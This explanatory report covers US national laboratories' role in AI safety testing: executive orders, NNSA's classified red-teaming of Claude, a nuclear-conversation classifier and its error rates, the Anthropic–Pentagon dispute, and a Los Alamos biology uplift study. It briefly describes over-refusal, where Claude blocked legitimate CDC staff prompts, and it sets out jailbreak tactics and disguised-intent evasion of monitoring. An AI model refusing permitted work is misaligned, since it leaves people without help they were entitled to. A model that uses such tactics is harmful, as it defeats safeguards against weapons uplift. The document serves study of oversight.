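# The US Department of Energy's National Laboratories as Sites for AI Safety Testing and Research

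## The laboratories, their overseers and what they were asked to test

The US Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories. Several of them, including Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne, grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The laboratories now work on particle physics, power grids, new materials and nuclear warheads. Since 2023 presidents of both parties have also turned to them to test whether artificial intelligence (AI) models sold by private companies could help someone build a weapon, and to build AI systems for science using the laboratories' supercomputers and data. The case for testing commercial models at a weapons laboratory rests on how the laboratories work and on what their staff may legally know.

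### Who runs the laboratories

Sixteen of the 17 laboratories follow a model that officials call "government-owned, contractor-operated". The government runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself. Under the contractor model, DOE funds the laboratory, sets its mission and usually owns the buildings, while a university, a company or a consortium of the two manages the site under contract and employs the scientists. The model dates from the 1940s, when the Army hired the University of California to run Los Alamos. Its main attraction is that a contractor can recruit and pay people outside civil service rules. So when a president gives a task to the Secretary of Energy, federal officials are responsible for it, but contractor employees often do most of the technical work.

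Three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the part of a warhead that explodes. Sandia, with sites in both states, engineers most of the rest, such as the arming and firing systems. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so these laboratories assess ageing warheads by computer simulation and by experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. NNSA also works to stop other states and terrorists from getting a bomb, so it oversees people who study how an outsider might try to make one as well as people who know how a weapon works.

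Ten others, including Argonne, Brookhaven and Oak Ridge, belong to DOE's Office of Science. They do mostly open research and let visiting scientists use their instruments, though Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest also do classified nuclear work. The remaining four work on applied energy and nuclear clean-up. The science laboratories' main contribution to AI is computing. Helena Fu (2023), who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told a House committee in December 2023 that the department's Frontier machine, at Oak Ridge, was then the fastest publicly benchmarked supercomputer in the world.

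### Three ways to test a model

Suppose a bakers' guild keeps a secret recipe for a prize loaf and worries that a chatbot could teach outsiders to bake it.

The guild might begin with an *evaluation*, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. A master baker writes a hundred questions about flour, fermentation and oven heat, gives them to the chatbot and marks the answers. Once the questions and marking scheme exist, a computer can run the same test on every new model.

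*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) describes *red-teaming* as experts testing systems by trying to break them. If a chatbot's developer has trained it to refuse questions about sensitive nuclear information, a nuclear expert on the red team might pose as a novelist who needs a realistic scene, or split a forbidden question into ten harmless-looking ones.

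Neither method measures *uplift*, the extra ability a person gains from using a model compared with using other sources. To measure it, the guild gives fifty beginners a library and the chatbot, and another fifty the library alone. If 30 people in the first group and 20 in the second bake a decent loaf, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A chatbot could get nearly every quiz question right and still give no uplift if any cookbook has the same answers.

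### Why a company cannot set the nuclear test

American law means that, for the most part, only people with access to nuclear weapons secrets can write the questions that matter when testing AI models on the subject. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secret called Restricted Data, and the Act of 1954, which is still in force, kept it with a revised definition. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Unlike most government secrets, which an official must classify, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from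 printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author said he had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government won a temporary injunction, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The case is relevant to language models because they also piece together information from public text.

An AI company that wants to test its own model for nuclear risk has trouble both writing the test and marking the answers. A useful test depends on knowing which facts separate a working design from a dud, and staff without security clearances are not allowed to know them. They can ask about textbook physics, but a high score there is weak evidence of uplift. They also cannot tell a fluent wrong answer from a fluent right one, and a cleared reader who tells them that a particular answer is correct discloses Restricted Data. A laboratory can therefore share an overall verdict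 more easily than marks for each answer, and the public tends to learn even less. NNSA was testing Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and Axios reported that the company did not disclose the findings because the work was sensitive.

The government has much less exclusive control over the knowledge needed for testing in chemistry and biology. No comparable statute classifies facts about pathogens as soon as they are discovered, much of the relevant knowledge is published in journals, and companies can hire specialists who are free to write and mark tests. The presidential directives divided responsibilities accordingly, although some work in these fields does need classified information.

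### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(b) of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), gave DOE its main AI testing task. Within 270 days (by 26 July 2024), the Secretary of Energy had to develop and, as far as law and funding allowed, carry out a plan for the department's own evaluation tools and AI testbeds. The order defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing".

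Several details in the clause mattered:

- The tools had to cover, at a minimum, outputs that could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure and energy-security threats. The remit was a good deal wider than bombs.
- They had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems can do. A test that only fitted the models of 2023 would not have met the requirement.
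- DOE could do the work solely to guard against these threats. It also had to develop guardrails, meaning safeguards that make a model less likely to produce such outputs.
- The department was to use existing solutions where it could, and to consult AI companies, academics, civil society and outside evaluators.

DOE had a supporting role in other parts of the order. Section 4.1(a) told the Commerce Department to work with DOE and the National Science Foundation on making testbeds available, a task that the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) and Commerce later cited in an agreement. Section 4.4(a) put the Department of Homeland Security in charge of studying how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and told it to consult DOE and the White House science office. In its summary of the order, DOE reversed these roles, describing itself and the science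 office as the evaluators and Homeland Security as the agency they would consult.

The order gave DOE no right to companies' models. Section 4.2 required companies training the largest models to report their own red-team results to the government, with Commerce in charge of collecting them, but no clause required any company to hand a model to a national laboratory. DOE was told to build testing tools but would depend on companies' goodwill for models to test.

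### The memorandum of October 2024

Section 4.8 of the same order required White House staff to draft a national security memorandum on AI. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024 as NSM-25 (White House, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), and it defined the nuclear task more specifically. Section 3.3(c) made the AI Safety Institute, a new body inside Commerce, the main point of contact for AI developers. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The section excluded nuclear risk from the institute's role, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE".

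Under Section 3.3(f)(iii), DOE's lead role required it, acting mainly through NNSA, to "seek to develop" within 120 days a capability for rapid, systematic testing of whether AI models could create or worsen nuclear and radiological risks. The preceding clause, on cyber risks, required the National Security Agency to "develop" such a capability, without the words "seek to". NNSA needed facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, and the tests could use Restricted Data. It also needed automated evaluations that staff would keep up to date, an interface for human red-teamers, and the technical and legal means to move models into the facilities quickly and securely. This applied to models from the government, models from a company's private servers and open-weight models that anyone can download.

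The deadlines ran as follows.

| Days allowed | Date | What DOE owed |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | A capability for rapid nuclear and radiological testing |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | First evaluations of a frontier model, finished within 30 days of NNSA's receiving it |
| 210 | 22 May 2025 | A roadmap for classified chemical and biological evaluations, drawn up with Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute |
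| 270 | 21 July 2025 | A first annual assessment for the President, and a pilot project able to host classified chemical and biological tests |

The 180-day task called for NNSA to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. Testing fine-tuned models matters because anyone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one can retrain it to remove its refusals. The 30-day period began only once NNSA had the model at a suitable level of classification, so it never began if a company did not provide its model.

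The annual assessment had to summarise each evaluation, say whether the tests were good enough, and recommend any corrective action. The memorandum mentioned steps to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act, so its drafters had evidently considered that a commercial product might itself disclose such data. The assessments went to the President through the national security adviser. Nothing required DOE to publish them, so outsiders have little way of knowing which ones it delivered.

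In chemistry and biology, DOE was more of a host. It shared responsibility for writing the roadmap, which had to include safeguards against tests being mistaken for weapons development, and it was to supply expertise and secure facilities through the pilot project. Homeland Security would provide threat information and help interpret the results. The memorandum also directed DOE to consider large-scale AI when planning new computing facilities, and to pilot the training and running of frontier-scale AI with federated data, which stays spread across several sites.

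In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), it brought in experts from DOE and several other agencies. Donald Trump had already won the presidential election, and every deadline in the table fell after his inauguration.

### What became of the two mandates

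Executive Order 14110 was the first to end. It was rescinded on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, according to the NIST notice *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The deadline for DOE's testbed plan had passed six months earlier. The rescission ended the instruction, but under its ordinary powers DOE could still use any tools the laboratories had already made.

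The memorandum lasted longer than many expected. After the election the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, noted that Trump could rescind it on his first day, but that national security policy tends to carry over between administrations. He left it in place. However, an order he signed on 23 January 2025 told officials to review everything done under Order 14110 and to suspend or revise whatever conflicted with the new policy, and the memorandum's first paragraph says that it carries out a section of Order 14110. NNSA's testing duty therefore remained formally in force for a little over nineteen months in all, but its future was uncertain.

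It ended on 5 June 2026, when section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called the old memorandum outdated and criticised "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. None of the stated reasons concerned nuclear tests.

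The public text of the new memorandum does not direct DOE to test models for nuclear risk. It names the Secretary of Energy in several places, two of which are close to the department's earlier work. Section 4(c) directs DOE and other agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure American AI. These may include joint red-team exercises, but their purpose is to protect models from theft and copying, not to assess how the models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Section 4(d) directs the Secretary to develop national security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, DOE's programme to speed up science with AI. The memorandum assigns the writing of standard test methods for national security AI to the Secretary of War, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence. An executive order signed three days earlier, the White House's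 *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up classified benchmarking of frontier models, but only for cyber capabilities and without naming DOE.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a change from voluntary testing through a civilian standards body to in-house testing, with assurance as a term of the contract. That is a fair account of the general shift, although testing for nuclear risk had never gone through the civilian body. The memo's main concern is whether an AI system will work reliably for the government that buys it.

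NNSA is no longer under a public presidential order to run the tests on a schedule and report on them. A nuclear testing task would still fit naturally in the classified annex that the new memorandum promised within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The memorandum also leaves untouched any authority that a department holds by law. The Atomic Energy Act still applies, so a company that wants a serious nuclear test of its model still has to go to DOE or to people DOE has cleared.

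DOE's website is a poor guide to the change. A stored copy of the U.S. Department of Energy's *AI*, a page on national security, shows that on 29 March 2026 the department still described itself as leading, through NNSA, the government's safety testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. This was at least formally correct, because NSM-25 was still in force. It is unclear whether the page had been revised since 2024, because it has no revision date and its sidebar, which includes an item dated 3 June 2025, can change separately from the main text. The wording suggests that the text is old, since the sentence about NNSA is almost identical to one in the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a press release from the day after Biden signed the memorandum.

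A second page, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is easier to date. DOE last modified it on 5 May 2026, a month before the rescission. It opens with the Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, so DOE had certainly rewritten part of it. It still says that DOE is "leading the way" in adversarial testing of AI models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, in line with "National Security Memoranda". The U.S. Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?*, an undated version of the same page, repeats the claim about testing but replaces "AI" with the department's newer label, "SI", throughout the passage.

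## Testing Claude for nuclear risk, 2024 to 2026

NNSA started testing Claude, a commercial AI model made by Anthropic, about six months before the October 2024 memorandum directed it to do so. Over the next sixteen months, the work grew from classified red-teaming into a filter for suspicious conversations about nuclear weapons. In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military contracts put the partnership in doubt.

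### The classified tests

Some sources date the start of NNSA's work with Anthropic to February 2024 and others to April. April is the better date for the tests themselves. In November 2024 Anthropic told Axios that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April, and it gave the same month when it announced an event with the national laboratories in early 2025. The February date comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model in May 2025, and refers to the company's formal partnership with NNSA. The agreement most likely came first and the testing two months later, though Anthropic has at other times dated the partnership to April too. The pilot's planned end date, February 2025, adds to the confusion.

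Claude 3 Sonnet was the mid-sized model of the three Anthropic released in March 2024. NNSA went on to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model released that June. The tests took place in a Top Secret environment, and Anthropic believes no frontier model had been placed in one before. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, helped prepare Claude for government use.

The secure setting matters because a question can reveal as much as an answer. If an NNSA expert typed a specific question about weapon design into the public version of Claude, it would go to a company's servers, and the question itself might contain Restricted Data. When a copy of the model runs inside a classified system, the expert can ask anything, and cleared colleagues can discuss exactly where an answer is wrong.

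Anthropic disclosed which models NNSA tested, when, and at what level of secrecy, but not the questions, the number of testers, how often Claude refused or how good its answers were. According to the May 2025 system card, Anthropic does not publish the results, and NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic's own staff may therefore not know in detail what Claude got right. The company told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

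Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude gave anyone uplift, and later events are weak evidence. Anthropic kept selling both models, so presumably nobody found anything alarming enough to withdraw them, although the company could have added safeguards without announcing why. NNSA thought the subject deserved more work after the first year, which could mean that the model knew slightly too much or that NNSA was being cautious about the next one. Even the full results might not answer the question, because red-teaming by weapons experts does not measure what a beginner would gain.

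The laboratories were also trying Claude out as a research tool. At the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam" in early 2025, laboratory scientists gave it real problems from their own fields. Anthropic said this built on the nuclear tests, which it now described as a way to find out how language models might help with nuclear security risks as well as add to them.

### From secrets to warning signs

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA's experts had a good idea of what a worrying conversation looks like. Anthropic wanted software that could recognise such conversations, but its staff could not legally learn why some questions were worrying.

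NNSA drew up a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that separate possible weapons work from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic described the list in August 2025.

The bakers' guild could likewise tell the chatbot's owner, without revealing the recipe, to watch for anyone who asks about a certain flour and a certain oven temperature in the same conversation. A list of such warning signs would still reveal that flour and temperature matter, so someone who knows the recipe has to decide how specific each entry can be. The guild may also have to leave out the sign that would best identify a skilled imitator, because it reveals too much.

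Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. It labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign as they happen.

To test the classifier, Anthropic needed conversations whose correct label it already knew. Using real ones would have meant showing users' private chats to a national security agency, so the company used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some not. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to their comments and repeated the process.

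Anthropic said that the hardest part, harder than the technical work, was co-operation between an agency that had to protect secrets and a company that had to protect its users' data.

### What the test scores mean

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, missed the other 5.2% and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, but Axios later corrected the story. The distinction matters because a miss lets a possible weapon-builder go undetected, while a false alarm puts someone like a physics student under suspicion.

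Anthropic did not publish the test's mix of harmful and harmless prompts, but it can be calculated from these percentages. The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts it missed, which amounted to 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. Harmful prompts therefore made up about 73% of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

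Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. When an event fails to occur in *n* independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For no false alarms in 80 prompts, the limit is 3/80, or nearly 4%. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in thirty could therefore have passed the test without an error. The detection rate is better established because it was measured on 220 harmful prompts, which give a plausible range of about 91% to 97%.

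A bigger doubt is whether the prompts resembled what real people write. Anthropic acknowledges that its artificial prompts were clear examples of one kind or the other and that real traffic was more complex. Someone seriously trying to build a weapon would presumably try to sound like a student or a historian. It is also unclear whether Anthropic used the prompts to train the classifier. The company describes using them to check it, whereas Axios reports that the company used them for both training and testing. Neither account mentions a separate set of prompts held back for a final test, and classifiers tend to do better on prompts that were used to develop them.

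### A million conversations

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. In a made-up example, 10 out of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
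| All | about 1,010 | about 998,990 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, even though the classifier has not performed badly. Harmless conversations outnumber real cases by so much that even a tiny error rate on them produces far more false flags than correct ones. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a classifier that flagged nothing would be right 99.999% of the time.

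The actual false-alarm rate could be higher or lower than 0.1%. The published test does not rule out a rate nearly forty times higher. The rate could also be lower, because the test used prompts that Anthropic wrote to test a nuclear classifier, while most real conversations are about subjects such as spreadsheets and holiday plans, which should be much easier to tell apart from weapons work.

With numbers like these, a flag can only justify a closer look. If the company closed every flagged account, it would punish about a hundred innocent users for each guilty one. Reviewers reading every flagged conversation, at five minutes each, would spend about 84 hours finding nine or ten harmful ones, and people who see a hundred false alarms in a row get careless. Reviewers without security clearances would often be unable to tell whether the technical content is dangerous.

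The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half the flags to be right. Adding a second check is probably easier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that another system dismisses 98% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. Human reviewers would then receive about 20 false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of their cases would be real. However, the second system would also dismiss, on average, half of one harmful conversation.

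### The classifier in live use

Anthropic uses a second check, which it calls hierarchical summarisation, to review several flagged conversations together. In 2025, when events in the Middle East had many people talking about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. With the extra context, the second check correctly identified them as harmless.

The best evidence that the classifier catches real attempts comes from an unplanned test. Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, entered deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and it flagged the prompts. They therefore could not have tailored the prompts to evade it or to make them easy to catch. Still, such prompts are probably easier to detect than those of someone patiently disguising their intent.

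Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well on real conversations, but it published no detection or false-alarm rate for live use. A live detection rate would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations the classifier missed.

The classifier is also limited by how much traffic it covers. In August 2025 it was an experimental addition that monitored an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. If that figure were 10%, a classifier with a 95% detection rate would catch fewer than one in ten harmful conversations. A serious project would probably need many conversations, though. Over thirty conversations, the chance of at least one flag would rise to about 95% if detections were independent. But a disguise that works once will often work again, so the true chance would be lower.

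Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

She is right that no public evidence shows Claude ever had dangerous information. But her argument holds only if the danger lies in the secrets themselves, and the *Progressive* case suggests that public sources may be enough. The classifier also responds to what the user seems to be trying to do, so it could identify someone trying to build a weapon even if Claude's answers were useless. The practical value of this depends on how much Claude can contribute, and the people who have tested that keep their results secret.

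### Sharing the method with other companies

A filter on one chatbot does little if users it refuses can switch to another. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic hoped other developers would set up similar arrangements with NNSA, and a company spokesperson told FedScoop that those developers could easily implement the tool.

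The Frontier Model Forum runs a group on nuclear risk from AI. Its stated aim, according to *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, is a shared understanding of the threats, how to test for them and how to reduce them. The group draws on member companies and outside specialists in nuclear security, non-proliferation and disarmament. It also considers threats beyond bomb design, such as an attack on a site that processes nuclear or radiological material.

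Little of this work is public. The Forum releases material only after domain experts have reviewed it, on the grounds that publications about AI and nuclear threats could be hazardous. The workstream's page lists no publications of its own, only the 2025 Axios article about Anthropic's classifier. This caution is reasonable, because anyone who obtained the list of indicators would learn what to avoid saying, but it also means the public cannot easily check which companies, if any, have followed Anthropic's example. Companies whose models people can download and run themselves could not use the method in the same way, because they do not see the conversations.

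### The order of February 2026

The dispute that threatened the partnership began with a separate project. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, was discussing the use of Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

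Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons work, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

The government held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military operates, and that a supplier should have no veto. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Emil Michael, an under secretary, later made the security argument in a memorandum, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises from a court opinion. Michael cited Anthropic's ability to alter the model and its guardrails. He also wrote that an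 Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the negotiations came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

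Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

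### What the order meant for the Energy Department

In DOE's first public response, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as the President had directed. The spokesperson did not say whether the nuclear tests had stopped.

It was also unclear how quickly DOE had to act. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that most agencies had to stop at once and only the Pentagon had six months, but Salem reported that agencies in general had six months.

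The order affected DOE's three kinds of work with Anthropic differently.

The red-teaming was the work most exposed to the ban. Testing Claude in a classified facility requires NNSA to run it there, which a plain reading of "all use" covers. Yet the October 2024 memorandum was still in force and directed NNSA to test frontier models. Together, the two instructions would have let NNSA test every leading company's models except those of Anthropic, which it had worked with since 2024. A ban on using a product is a poor reason to stop checking whether the public version is dangerous, but Trump's post made no exception for safety tests.

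The classifier was at much less risk because Anthropic runs it on its own systems to monitor its own customers, so it doesn't depend on use by any federal agency. But the company stood to lose NNSA's help in keeping it up to date. Without that help, the list of indicators would gradually become outdated as models improved and users found new ways to phrase their questions.

Of the three, the laboratories' everyday use of Claude involved the most people. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reported that Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, and at Lawrence Berkeley, an Office of Science laboratory. As a DOE laboratory, Livermore came under the President's order. Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic could also have affected firms in the consortium behind Livermore's contractor, such as Bechtel, that do business with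 the military. Meanwhile, the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, ended the agreement that had made Claude widely available to agencies and removed Anthropic from its main list of suppliers.

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to adjust it. Weapons laboratories that use the commercial version could face a similar problem. Scientists at Livermore are among the people whose legitimate questions are most likely to resemble weapons work, and a nuclear filter designed for the general public could easily block those questions.

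### Two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March 2026, because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Measures at issue | Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and a designation under a defence procurement law | A designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the Pentagon's own supply chain |
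| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures while the case continued | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: found the measures unlawful | 25 September: upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The March ruling matters most for DOE because it came within a month of Trump's post. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasts it with the response of the appeals judges, who were more sympathetic to the government two weeks later. The judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judicial interference in the supply of AI during an active military conflict.

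In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government's whole justification was one four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already deployed in national security systems. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin thought the government's own conduct contradicted its claim that Anthropic was a danger. Days before making that claim, Hegseth had proposed to treat the company as essential to national security, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards.

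The appeals court, considering a different law, reached a different conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supply chain risk exists if a company can "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the company's motives. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for campaigning on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

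Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems more natural for a statute that lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". The majority's reading is also awkward for AI safety because, taken literally, it could cover any safeguard that makes a model refuse a request, including one that a company had designed with NNSA's help.

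The two rulings are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The designation that survived concerns the Pentagon's own systems and contractors, so it would matter to a national laboratory mainly when the laboratory does work for the Pentagon. The President's ban applied directly to DOE, but Reuters reports that Lin blocked it. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* describes the bar on enforcement as permanent.

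Lin ruled for the government on some claims about agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim measures. In March, DOE had announced only a review of contracts, which might well count as an interim measure, so the judgment could give Anthropic less protection at DOE than the headlines suggested.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

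### The partnership since the order

A court victory does not oblige DOE to work with Anthropic. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI suppliers, and the same is presumably true of DOE. When the nuclear tests began, the obvious weakness of a voluntary system was that a company might decline to provide its model. The events of 2026 showed that the government might also turn away a company willing to be tested.

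NNSA's formal duty to test ended in June 2026. Since then, any tests of Claude have been voluntary for both NNSA and Anthropic, unless a classified order requires them. Coverage of the dispute has focused on the Pentagon and the courts, and it does not make clear how DOE's review ended or whether the red-teaming resumed.

Other parts of the government kept working with the company. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported in June on tests in which Anthropic's most advanced model looked for weaknesses in classified networks. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, told a hearing that the model had broken into almost all of them within hours. In August Lin noted that the government was discussing further work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas. These were cyber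 tests, so they are not evidence that the nuclear work continued. They do make it less likely that the February order ended all classified testing with the company.

But relations remained tense. In June the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible security problem. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, but said it did not think the concern justified the measure.

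By September Anthropic was releasing their successors, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, describes the two as the same model with different levels of protection. According to its executive summary, Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards in high-risk fields "such as biology and cybersecurity". These are only examples, so the omission of nuclear weapons is not a sign that Anthropic has dropped its nuclear safeguards.

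## Los Alamos, OpenAI and tests for chemical and biological risk

NNSA's tests of Claude depended on facts that only people with security clearances may know. In biology, most of the facts are in journals and textbooks, and beginners mainly lack the skill to use them. Los Alamos has tried to measure whether AI can give beginners that skill, in a small study using models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

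### Why a written test can mislead

The bakers' guild could ask its chatbot how long to knead a dough and mark the answer right or wrong, but the mark would not show whether a beginner who reads the answer can feel when the dough is ready. Laboratory biology requires many similar judgements, such as whether cells look healthy. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, and people usually learn it by working next to someone who has it.

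A written test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions for many of these tests in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

A text-only exam can also make a model look safer than it is, because it doesn't test whether the model can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. A model that fails half the questions might still help someone who would otherwise have given up early.

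Skill matters more in biological work than in nuclear weapons work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, note that governments can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, whereas biological agents occur in nature and grow with common laboratory equipment. Even someone with a perfect AI tutor would need plutonium or enriched uranium to build a nuclear bomb, while lack of skill is one of the main obstacles to working with a pathogen. Chemistry is probably somewhere in between, because governments restrict some of the ingredients, but the public bench studies described here all concern biology.

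### The study announced in July 2024

On 10 July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced what they called the first laboratory experiment on frontier models that handle images and speech as well as text (OpenAI, 2024). Participants would use GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time, including its unreleased real-time voice system. A beginner could point a camera at the bench and ask what to do next.

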